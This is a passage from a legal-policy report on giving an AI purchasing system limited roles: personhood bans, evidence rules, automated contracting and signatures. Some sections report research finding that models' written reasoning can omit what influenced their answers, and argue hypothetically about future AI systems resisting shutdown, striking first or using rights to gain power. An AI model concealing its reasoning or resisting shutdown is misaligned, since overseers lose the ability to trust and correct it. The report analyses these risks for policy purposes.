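The bill would then make the owner or user who directed or employed the system responsible for any harm it caused, even through misuse. Developers and manufacturers would be responsible for defects, and any attempt to hold the system itself liable would be void. But the bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" the system, so the company that wrote the purchasing software might count both as an owner, with broad responsibility, and as a developer, with responsibility only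 for defects. A court would have to decide how far the company's responsibility extends.

The remaining clauses mostly support this scheme. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and report serious incidents promptly. Nobody could escape liability merely by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". A victim could bring a claim against a parent company that had deliberately underfunded its AI subsidiary.

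Ohio had not enacted the bill by September 2026, when Alexander and Caviola published their count, and there is no sign of a vote since. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the two-year session ends on 31 December. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but Oklahoma is missing from the September count too. Its legislature must adjourn by the end of May, so that bill has probably lapsed. The Kentucky plan that James reported in September is still a proposal, since the state's next regular session doesn't open until January 2027.

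### What a ban on personhood leaves open

None of the four enacted bans stops a city from agreeing to be bound by what its software does, since the city is already a legal person. Alexander and Caviola expect the bans to have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no legal rights to lose. The bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood through their own decisions.

The four bans also don't address whether an AI system can be a company's manager, so an arrangement like Delaware's AIC might be lawful even in a state that bans AI personhood. Ohio's clause on posts would bar AI systems from that role.

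All four statutes, and Ohio's bill, would probably allow every grant on the purchasing office's list, provided the office didn't give the system a manager's job. The office's own purchasing rules are a greater risk. It should check them for the words "person", "officer" and "official", and for any requirement that someone sign, decide or certify personally.

### The case for refusal

Opponents of AI standing can accept all this and still think legislators should refuse to grant it. Their argument starts with accountability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on keeping autonomous systems answerable to law, states that "you cannot put an AI system in jail". Nobody can jail a company either, but its directors may lose their money, their posts or their liberty. The current answer, as the paper describes it, is to trace everything an AI system does back to a legal person and ultimately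 to human beings.

Standing could break that chain if it let the people at the end of it blame the AI system instead. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, warns that victims might be left to sue an AI system that its developers had never properly funded. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, thinks that corporate rights are the closest precedent for robot rights and that they have weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

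Companies already look for ways to avoid blame. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that product-liability law did not apply because the company offered a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument.

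The case is good evidence of the motive, but it doesn't show that banning personhood would help, because neither of Character.AI's arguments required the chatbot to be a person. California's legislators chose a more direct remedy that doesn't change the system's legal status. As Kalantry explains, a defendant there can't escape a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Some sponsors have a religious objection instead. Claggett appeals to *imago dei*, the doctrine that only human beings bear God's image, and has told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Kalantry, who interviewed or wrote to sponsors in Idaho and Utah, found that they reserved personhood for genetic human beings. This is hard to reconcile with their own statutes, which let companies remain legal persons. Kalantry also opposes AI personhood for now, but for reasons that could stop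 applying. Kalantry argues that current systems have no morally relevant interests and that personhood would harm the public.

### "The Rights Monster"

Hoel and Aguirre make the fullest case that small grants of legal status lead to large ones. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. They don't rule out conscious machines. They think natural personhood requires a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and can be good or bad for whoever has it, and that current AI systems lack this.

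Hoel and Aguirre then consider company-style personhood, which they trace to a commentary on church law by Pope Innocent IV in 1250. Innocent explained how a monastery could have rights, but treated those rights as different in kind from a human being's because a monastery has no soul. Hoel and Aguirre doubt that anyone could keep the two kinds of rights separate for AI. People rarely mistake a monastery for a person, but an AI system talks like one and can argue for its own rights.

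Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, explains how the first grant might lead to others. Rights give their holder both freedom from control and the power to act, so an AI system could use the rights it had to press for more. A system with its own money could, for example, pay lawyers to argue for its right to free speech. If AI systems ever gained the vote, they would soon outnumber human voters, because software is easy to copy. The end of this process is the "rights monster", a population of AI systems whose rights leave people with little power.

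Hoel thinks proposals for AI-run companies, such as Delaware's, could give AI systems a shortcut to legal rights in 2027. Companies now have many of the rights people have, including the right to spend money on elections, and Hoel concludes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too".

This warning goes too far for a company with human owners. Its chief executive may approve a political donation, but the money belongs to the company and the owners can dismiss the executive. The warning is much stronger for a company with no human owners, or with owners who cannot replace the AI system, because nobody else could then use the company's rights.

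Hoel and Aguirre make several recommendations:

- Natural persons should control AI systems.
- AI systems should be on a register.
- People should be able to read an AI system's decisions in court, so that nobody can use the system as a shield against liability.
- Developers should build "qualiaphobic" neural networks, meaning networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

The first three would fit the purchasing role well. The office could name an official with the power to stop any order, register the system and its spending limits, and record the reasons for each ranking in a form a judge could follow. The furniture maker in second place could then see why it lost. The office could do less about the fourth, which is meant to make the refusal of personhood morally consistent. Scientists don't agree on a test for consciousness, so a buyer has no good way to check a seller's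 claim that its software has none.

Hoel would also reserve rights for human beings and the organisations they make up, "which can include AI". A city that uses an AI system under an official's control is one of those organisations. The paper is therefore a poor argument against the purchasing role, even though Hoel warns in the abstract against "almost any rights granted to AI".

### The case against permanent bans

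Rost mainly objects that none of the bans has a sunset clause, which would make a ban expire unless legislators renewed it. Rost doesn't think any current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade. A ban could expire after ten years, or a new scientific assessment by the National Academies could trigger a review. Calling the bans "permanent" is a little strong, since legislators can repeal an ordinary statute at any time, but without a deadline they may never do so.

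Alexander and Caviola would replace broad bans with narrow ones aimed at particular dangers. A legislature worried about elections could bar AI systems from voting, and one worried about concentrated wealth could bar them from holding bank accounts or trading shares. Alexander and Caviola would also let researchers and policymakers try limited forms of status on a small scale, then adjust or abandon them. This approach is close to the role-by-role method, and it suits the purchasing office better than a general ban or a general grant because the office can see which incident caused a problem.

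Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have a more ambitious reason to keep the option open. They are concerned with future AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals, some of which people won't share. Each side would then have a reason to strike first. People would want to shut the system down before it became too powerful, and the system would want to stop them before they could. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better by leaving each other alone but neither could trust the other to do so.

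Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by letting such systems own property, make contracts and sue over injuries. A system that could sell its work and keep the payment would gain from continued trade, and an attack would put that income at risk. Protecting them from cruelty would not have the same effect, because it gives neither side anything to trade. Alexander and Caviola add that a court could punish such a system by taking its money or cutting off its access to computing power, even if it wasn't conscious.

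Alexander and Caviola acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the plan would make people safer. A company's managers obey the law partly because they fear prison and angry shareholders, and an AI system might respond to penalties differently. Owning property would give a system something to lose, but it would also give a hostile system the means to gain power. A system strong enough to take what it wanted might not care about its legal rights.

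The proposal does little for the purchasing office, which isn't bargaining with its system and can switch it off. A small, revocable grant also wouldn't serve Salib and Goldstein's purpose, because a system has no reason to value property that its owner can take back at any time. Their purpose requires the secure, open-ended rights that Hoel and Aguirre most fear.

### How far the slippery slope reaches

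The slippery-slope argument is strongest against legal rights that help their holder obtain more rights. The right to own property is one, because an AI system could use its property to pay for lawyers, lobbying and more copies of itself. Immunity from being switched off is another, because it removes the easiest way to correct a mistake. The argument is a good reason not to create a company with nobody above its AI manager, since that would combine both.

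The purchasing role has neither feature. The system owns nothing, it can't raise its own ceiling, and the office can end the role. Copying could still cause trouble if ten copies each had a ceiling of 25,000 euros an order, so the monthly cap should apply to the post, not to each copy.

People might be able to keep control of AI systems even if those systems had much stronger rights. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch for dangerous AI systems even if they had the status of natural persons. The switch would suspend the system and save its state so that someone could restart it, since permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, withdrawing a purchasing power from software with no rights should be legally simple.

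A limited status could also grow into broader rights through the courts. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law develops by analogy, so a lawyer could cite the rights of companies in support of rights for AI systems. A lawyer could cite the purchasing system's power to order in the same way. The office can weaken the analogy by stating in the appointment that the system acts only for the city and holds nothing for itself, but it can't guarantee how a future judge will read that statement.

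Commercial pressure is harder to guard against. American companies outgrew their narrow charters partly because they had owners with money and votes who stood to gain. The purchasing system does not stand to gain from wider powers, but the company that sells it does, and so does a busy office that finds approvals tedious. The ceiling might rise from 25,000 euros to 50,000 and then to 250,000 without anyone proposing a right for the system. An exclusion statute would not stop this, because the system would still not be a legal person.

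## Letting AI output count as evidence

Supplying evidence is the safest role to grant the purchasing system, because a record doesn't change anyone's legal position by itself. When the furniture maker sues over coming second, the office can give the court the system's comparison of the bids without anyone treating the system as a witness. The difficulty is giving the furniture maker a fair chance to challenge the comparison.

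A European city's courts will apply their own rules, and judges in much of continental Europe weigh evidence freely, with few limits on what they may consider. The American federal rules are more detailed, and a committee of judges and lawyers has spent three years studying whether those rules are adequate for AI output.

### What a witness has to do

A witness in an American federal court swears or affirms that they will tell the truth. Ordinary witnesses may speak only about what they know personally, while experts may also give opinions. The other side then cross-examines the witness, and a witness who deliberately lies about something important can go to prison for perjury.

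An AI system can recite an oath, but an oath works through conscience or fear of punishment, and there is no good evidence that the system has either. It also cannot go to prison and has no money to pay a fine. Still, if it logs each bid as it arrives, its record of the times is probably more accurate than a clerk's memory. But a language model can also invent a delivery date that looks just like a real one. The system can answer a cross-examiner's questions, though its answers may not accurately describe what it did earlier.

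People can supply much of what AI output lacks as evidence, though cross-examination is harder to replace. An official can swear to how the office made and kept the log, and can be prosecuted for lying. The software company can guarantee in its contract that the records are accurate and pay compensation if they are false.

### How American courts treat machine output now

The hearsay rule generally stops a party from proving a fact by repeating what someone said out of court, because the other side can't cross-examine the absent speaker. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so output a machine generates by itself is generally not hearsay.

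In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man convicted of illegally re-entering the United States said border agents had arrested him in Mexico. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court held that the marker and its coordinates were not hearsay because the program had generated them. A label typed by a person would have been hearsay. The purchasing log could contain both kinds of material, such as automatic arrival times and an official's note that a supplier is unreliable.

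A party must also authenticate a record by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person's written certificate can replace a live witness.

Authentication doesn't establish that the output is correct. A ranking can be exactly what the system produced on 3 March and still depend on a misread price. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the complaint that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. It also cites a warning, in a memo to the rules committee, that repeal could make simple machine evidence harder to authenticate.

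Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, is stricter. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. If a procurement expert relies on the system's ranking, the judge can examine the software under this rule too.

It is much less clear what happens when the person presenting the output isn't an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. In an abstract that appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

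### Roth's case for testing machines as sources

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts were treating machine output as hearsay, as a physical object or as part of a human expert's method. She argued that none of these categories fits output whose value depends on whether the machine is a credible source.

A human speaker may lie, speak ambiguously, misremember or misperceive. Roth identified similar "black box dangers" in machines, which can be false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound even if they have no intentions. The company that sells the purchasing software might program it to favour suppliers that pay a commission. A score of 2 might mean second place or two points out of ten. The software might read the price of a four-chair pack as the price of one chair. A judge who saw only the final ranking could not detect any of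 these faults.

An oath and a turn in the witness box would do little about such faults, so Roth proposed other safeguards:

- Before any dispute, developers and operators would follow protocols for designing and running the machine.
- Before trial, the other side would get access to the machine and information about it.
- At trial, the other side could challenge the machine's credibility, for example by showing that it had given inconsistent answers.
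- Judges could instruct jurors about particular risks or, in some cases, require corroborating evidence.

Roth also argued that a machine can be a "witness" under a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses. The defendant would then be entitled to a real opportunity to impeach the machine, which might not involve questioning it in court. The furniture maker's case is civil, so that right wouldn't apply.

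The argument suits a role-by-role approach because it does not depend on whether the machine is a person. One of its remedies, access to source code, is less useful now than it once was. Source code can reveal a hidden rule in a program that people wrote line by line, but it reveals much less about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training. For the purchasing system, running tests would be more useful than having a copy of the code.

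### The rise and stall of Rule 707

In June 2025 the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees, approved a draft Rule 707 for public comment. It was meant to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by presenting a machine's conclusions without an expert. If a machine's conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the judge would have to apply Rule 702's four tests to it. The draft covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments.

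The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 wanted revisions, and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought the wording too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covered a computer printout. Roth preferred "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2026) urged the committee to pause because the technology was changing quickly. According to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

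Some critics feared that the rule would let parties use AI evidence without a human expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the law, since the draft only added a test. But an official rule can make a practice look respectable, and the committee now states in its explanatory note that the rule isn't meant to encourage parties to replace live experts with AI.

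At the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026, the Justice Department's representative said the problem had not yet arisen and preferred to have no Rule 707, because trial judges could already demand experts. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents. Similarly, the purchasing log contains both prices that the system copied from the bids and quality scores that it worked out itself.

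Committee members favoured a narrower redraft, limited to AI. It would work as follows:

1. The party offering the evidence would have to satisfy the same four tests as under Rule 702.
2. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.
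3. The other side would get reasonable notice.
4. The rule would not apply to facts that a judge may accept without proof. Courts already do this with distances from Google Maps.

The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This clearly covers a system that ranks bids, but it might also cover a simple spreadsheet formula, so the definition is still open to the complaint that it is too broad.

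The accompanying note is more useful to the purchasing office than the rule itself. Under the note, judges would consider whether the training data suited the case, whether anyone had validated the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. They would also consider what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone could reproduce the output. If nobody could explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, although an expert could overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate.

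The advisory committee decided in May to study the redraft further instead of publishing it. The Standing Committee met on 3 and 4 June, and the U.S. Courts (2026) report on that meeting lists Rule 707 only as under continued consideration, with no vote on it.

The next step was a conference with technical experts and practising lawyers on 15 October, according to Lexvisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says one purpose was to ask whether the rule was necessary at all. There is no sign that the conference produced a new draft or a vote. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even a rule published for comment in summer 2026 could not have taken effect before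 December 2028, so the gap will last for years unless trial judges close it case by case.

Ontario was still moving ahead with new rules on AI-generated evidence in November, when its Civil Rules Committee expected to release the text, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

### Bellin's hearsay alternative

Bellin would close the American gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness generally couldn't repeat what an AI system had told them, just as a witness generally can't repeat what a neighbour said. The existing exceptions would still admit the more trustworthy statements.

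The advisory committee had already considered hearsay rules a poor fit for AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is weakened by the many hearsay exceptions that admit statements from people who never appear in court, based on the circumstances in which they made them.

One exception covers records that an organisation makes routinely. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier version of it to an account that a train driver gave the railway two days after a crossing accident. The railway's business was running trains, and the account was mainly useful for litigation. If American courts treated AI statements the same way, the purchasing system's routine log could qualify, but an explanation that the city requested after the furniture maker sued probably could not.

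### Three ways to test the output

A court could receive an AI system's output by having a person explain the record, by applying the tests for expert opinion, or by questioning the system itself. Each is a more ambitious use of AI evidence than the one before, but this order doesn't rank their reliability, because each lets the other side test something different.

| Form of evidence | What the other side can test | What may remain untested |
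|---|---|---|
| A record explained by a human | Missing entries, later edits, wrong inputs and the official's honesty | Whether the ranking method is sound |
| Output tested as expert opinion | The data, the method, the error rate and whether the system suits this kind of tender | Why the system reached this particular result |
| Answers from the system itself | Consistency, and how the ranking changes when someone changes a bid | Whether the answers describe what happened at the time |

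American federal courts have no procedure for calling an AI system as a witness, because their rules provide for "every person" to testify. A court-appointed expert could still question the system outside the courtroom and report the results.

The most useful way to question the system would be to experiment on it. The expert could give the system the original bids again, change only the furniture maker's name, and repeat the comparison a hundred times. If the firm came first more often under another name, that would be good evidence of bias. No human buyer could judge the same bid a hundred times without remembering the earlier attempts. The experiment needs the original software version, settings and documents, so the office has to preserve all three. Asking the system why it ranked the firm second is much easier, but the answer is weaker evidence.

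### Whether an AI system's explanations match its reasoning

A language model may not have access to the process that produced its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

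The reasoning that some models write out before they answer can also omit what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

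Other work suggests that models have some ability to report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. The result is scientifically interesting, but the ability is far too unreliable for use in court.

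These models are old, and the percentages may be different for the system a city would buy today. But a fluent explanation is still not evidence that the explanation is accurate. If a supplier's famous brand swayed the ranking the way the professor's opinion swayed the test answers, the written reasons might discuss only price and delivery.

A record's contents therefore matter more than its timing. A log made during the comparison is strong evidence of which documents the system opened, what figures it extracted and what scores it assigned, if ordinary software recorded these events automatically. Reasons the model wrote at the same time are weaker evidence, because they may leave out something that influenced the result. An explanation generated months later is weaker still, because the model may have changed and whoever prompts it may have the lawsuit in mind.

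### The furniture maker's challenge

Suppose the furniture maker offered chairs at 48 euros each, two euros below the winner's price, and promised delivery in four weeks. The city could use the log to prove that the system ranked the bid second and gave it a low score for delivery. The log would then be a record of an event, and an official who knows how the office keeps it could explain it. If the city used the ranking to prove that the bid was worse, it would be offering the system's opinion, and a court should expect the kind of proof that Rule 702 requires.

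The furniture maker may also want to use the system's output as evidence, for example if the system later produced a statement that it had marked the firm down for being small. Under the Rule 707 redraft, however, the party offering AI evidence has to show that it is reliable, and the firm has no access to the software. The office's contract to buy the system should therefore let a losing bidder's expert test it, under a duty of confidentiality.

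The firm might also allege that the city fabricated the log. Such challenges are rare so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 American judges who answered a survey had faced one involving a deepfake. Under a separate American draft, Rule 901(c), the challenger would first have to produce some evidence that generative AI was used to fabricate the item. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The office can prepare for such a challenge at little expense by depositing a copy of the log with an outside body on the day it announces the result.

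The terms of the evidence role should require the office to keep the bids, the figures extracted from them, the scores, the instructions, the software version and any human changes. The office should label the system's written reasons as machine-generated and never offer them as the only proof of why a bid lost. A public body may separately owe a losing bidder reasons for its decision, and an official must be able to defend those reasons.

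With these records, the furniture maker might not need the system's explanation. Its expert could find that the software had read "4 weeks" as "4 months", correct the figure, and rerun the comparison to see whether the firm came first.

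## Letting an AI system sign and make contracts

Unlike a record of the bids, an order for chairs obliges the city to pay. An order usually carries some kind of signature, which can do three separate things: show that someone agrees to the terms, identify who has to keep to them, and confirm a fact, as when a school caretaker signs a delivery note to show that 400 chairs arrived undamaged.

Software can easily show agreement, since an automatic "order placed" message does so as clearly as a clerk's initials. But the message identifies who has to pay only if a rule of attribution links it to somebody. It is harder still for software to vouch for a fact. A caretaker's signature confirming a number of chairs is worth something because the caretaker counted them and will be in trouble if the number is false.

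### Contracts that nobody read

American law allowed automated systems to form contracts before modern AI existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 text that almost every state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting "without review or action by an individual". Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent and a person can form one too, for example when a stationer clicks "accept" on an order that the city's system generated.

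An electronic agent is not a legal agent, despite its name, but it can form contracts for its user, as Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic signature needs a person who intends to sign. If a city sets up a system to sign its orders, the city supplies that intention, and under UETA's official comments, the system's actions count as the city's own.

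The federal E-SIGN Act (2000), which covers interstate and foreign commerce, bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. The Act has no rules for attribution, so courts must look to other law.

UETA's special rule on mistakes mainly protects people who deal with somebody else's software. Suppose a supplier's clerk types 5 euros instead of 50 into the city's portal, and the portal offers no chance to correct it. Under a rule like UETA's, the clerk can undo the error by reporting it promptly and returning anything received. If the city's own system ordered ten times too many chairs, the city could not use that rule and would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

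UETA's drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions. They acknowledged in their comments that AI might produce programs that act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws for national legislatures to copy. In July 2024 it adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which expressly covers systems whose output can vary. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide.

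As under the similar American rule, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. For attribution, the parties can agree on a procedure, such as the rules of a trading platform. If they haven't, the Model Law attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the chair order, all of these point to the city, even if the software company runs the servers.

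The city could not avoid attribution just because the order surprised it. An optional article may still help the city by preventing the supplier from relying on the order if the city could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the city didn't expect it. If the tender was for 400 chairs, the city has a good case on both points, since the supplier had seen the correct number when it bid. If the tender gave no number, the supplier might reasonably have thought the city was refurnishing all its schools, and the article probably wouldn't help.

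The Model Law gives the system no legal status. The guide calls automated systems tools with "no independent will or legal personality", and the drafters wrote "action" instead of "decision" to avoid implying that the software has a will. Another article stops a business from using automation as an excuse for breaking other laws. If the purchasing rules require the city to consider every bid that arrives on time, the city can't defend a missed bid by blaming the system.

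There is no sign that any country had enacted the Model Law by December 2026. UNCITRAL's status table, updated on 1 September, has no column for it, so the table is weak evidence either way (UNCITRAL, 2026). The model-law enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) counted for 2025 were all of older texts.

In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius adopted some similar rules in *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*. The Act replaces the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system" and confirms that such systems can form contracts with people or with each other. It lets people withdraw typing errors, but it has no rule for unexpected output and doesn't mention the Model Law. It will take effect on dates that the government proclaims.

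More laws on automated contracting may come through the Commonwealth, whose 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade covers the subject, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes the model law as a way to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

The best-known case about a mistake between two programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal decision involving a cryptocurrency exchange.

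Quoine ran the exchange and placed most of the standing offers that kept trade moving on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing offers in the market for trading bitcoin and ether. Over the next six days the existing offers ran down.

B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set its prices from the offers already on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price in case there were too few offers. The fallback for selling one ether was 10 bitcoin, while the market rate was about 0.04.

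On 19 April the fallback took effect. The shortage of offers also led Quoine's platform to calculate that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a term that made filled orders "irreversible". Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably.

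The court therefore had to decide what B2C2 knew, although nobody at the firm was aware of the trades as they happened. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority reasoned that such a program does only what it was programmed to do, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from the mistake. They would also have counted anything that he, or whoever ran the program, learned before the trades.

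The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback mainly to keep the software running, and never saw a sale at that price as a real possibility. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them. Four of the five judges were in the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

### When nobody chose the terms

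The programmer test worked in *Quoine* because Boonen had typed the number 10 and could explain why. It works less well when a model chooses the terms. An engineer can often configure a language model to repeat the same answer to the same prompt, but nobody will have chosen that answer the way Boonen chose his price.

Suppose the chair supplier uses an AI sales system to handle the order for 4,000 chairs. The system records in its log that the tender was for 400 but accepts the order anyway. If a human clerk had written that note, the city would have strong evidence that the supplier knew of the mistake. But the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the tender, and the sales manager who told the system to accept profitable orders has not seen this order. Under the programmer test, the supplier could therefore be better off because it automated the job.

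The majority in *Quoine* had considered a similar objection. Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, warned that firms could escape the law of mistake by trading through algorithms, and that no programmer can foresee a particular future error. The judges replied that the programmer only needs to have known of the type of mistake.

A court could adapt this answer by asking whether the sales manager knew that the system would accept obviously mistaken orders and left it that way to profit from them. This test probably wouldn't cover a manager who was merely careless, because carelessness is neither actual knowledge nor sharp practice.

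UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when an AI system makes its contract. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put the system into operation. The drafters eventually left the matter to judges.

The Model Law's optional article works better for the sales system, because a court can use the tender documents alone to decide what the supplier should have known. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, took a similar approach, asking what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Either test gives a business less reason to keep its staff ignorant of what its software accepts.

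### Signatures that vouch

An audit opinion requires somebody to take responsibility for a judgement, rather than for payment as with an order. After examining a company's accounts, an auditor uses the opinion to tell investors that he or she thinks the accounts give a fair picture. European Union law requires an individual auditor who carried out the work to sign the report, even if the company hired a large firm. An AI system may well check more invoices than the auditor could, but it cannot lose a professional licence as the auditor can.

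A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have support. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him citations to cases that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The signature did not ensure that the filing was accurate, but it made clear who was responsible for it. Sworn statements depend even more on the signer, who risks a perjury charge.

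Researchers who put their names on a scientific paper claim credit for it and accept responsibility for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. It rules out chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy.

In 2026, mathematicians were arguing about whether AI systems should be credited as authors. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

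Anthropic's practice usefully lets readers know where the argument came from. But a reader who finds an error needs someone who will correct or withdraw the paper. Naming a company provides that, unlike naming the model, although it leaves unclear who checked the work.

Mathematics needs this kind of vouching less than most fields because proof-checking software can confirm a proof. A person should still confirm that the software checked the same theorem stated in the paper, and that the paper credits earlier work. Journals could record separately what produced the result and who is responsible for it.

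### What the purchasing system may sign

In European Union law, a "signatory" is a human being. An organisation instead uses an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the organisation and has not changed since. If the city is in the EU and its purchasing rules don't require a personal signature, its AI system should therefore apply the city's seal to small orders rather than sign them in its own name.

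| Document | Who signs or seals it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt for a bid | The system, with the city's seal | Shows when the bid arrived |
| Order from an approved supplier, up to 25,000 euros | The system, with the city's seal | Commits the city to pay |
| Larger order | A named official | Commits the city and shows that a person approved the order |
| Award of a tender, with reasons | A named official | Vouches that the comparison was fair |
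| Certificate about the log, for a court | The official who keeps the log | Vouches for how the office made and kept it |
| Delivery note | The person who counted the goods | Vouches for their number and condition |
| Declaration of no conflict of interest | Each official involved | Vouches for that official's own interests |

The software company should sign a declaration too, stating whether any supplier pays it a commission.

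For a small order, the signature block could read:

> The City places this order and will pay for it. The City's purchasing system issued it automatically, and no official reviewed it. The system may order only from approved suppliers, up to 25,000 euros an order. The tender was for 400 chairs. If the quantity or price looks wrong, contact [name], Head of Purchasing, before you deliver.

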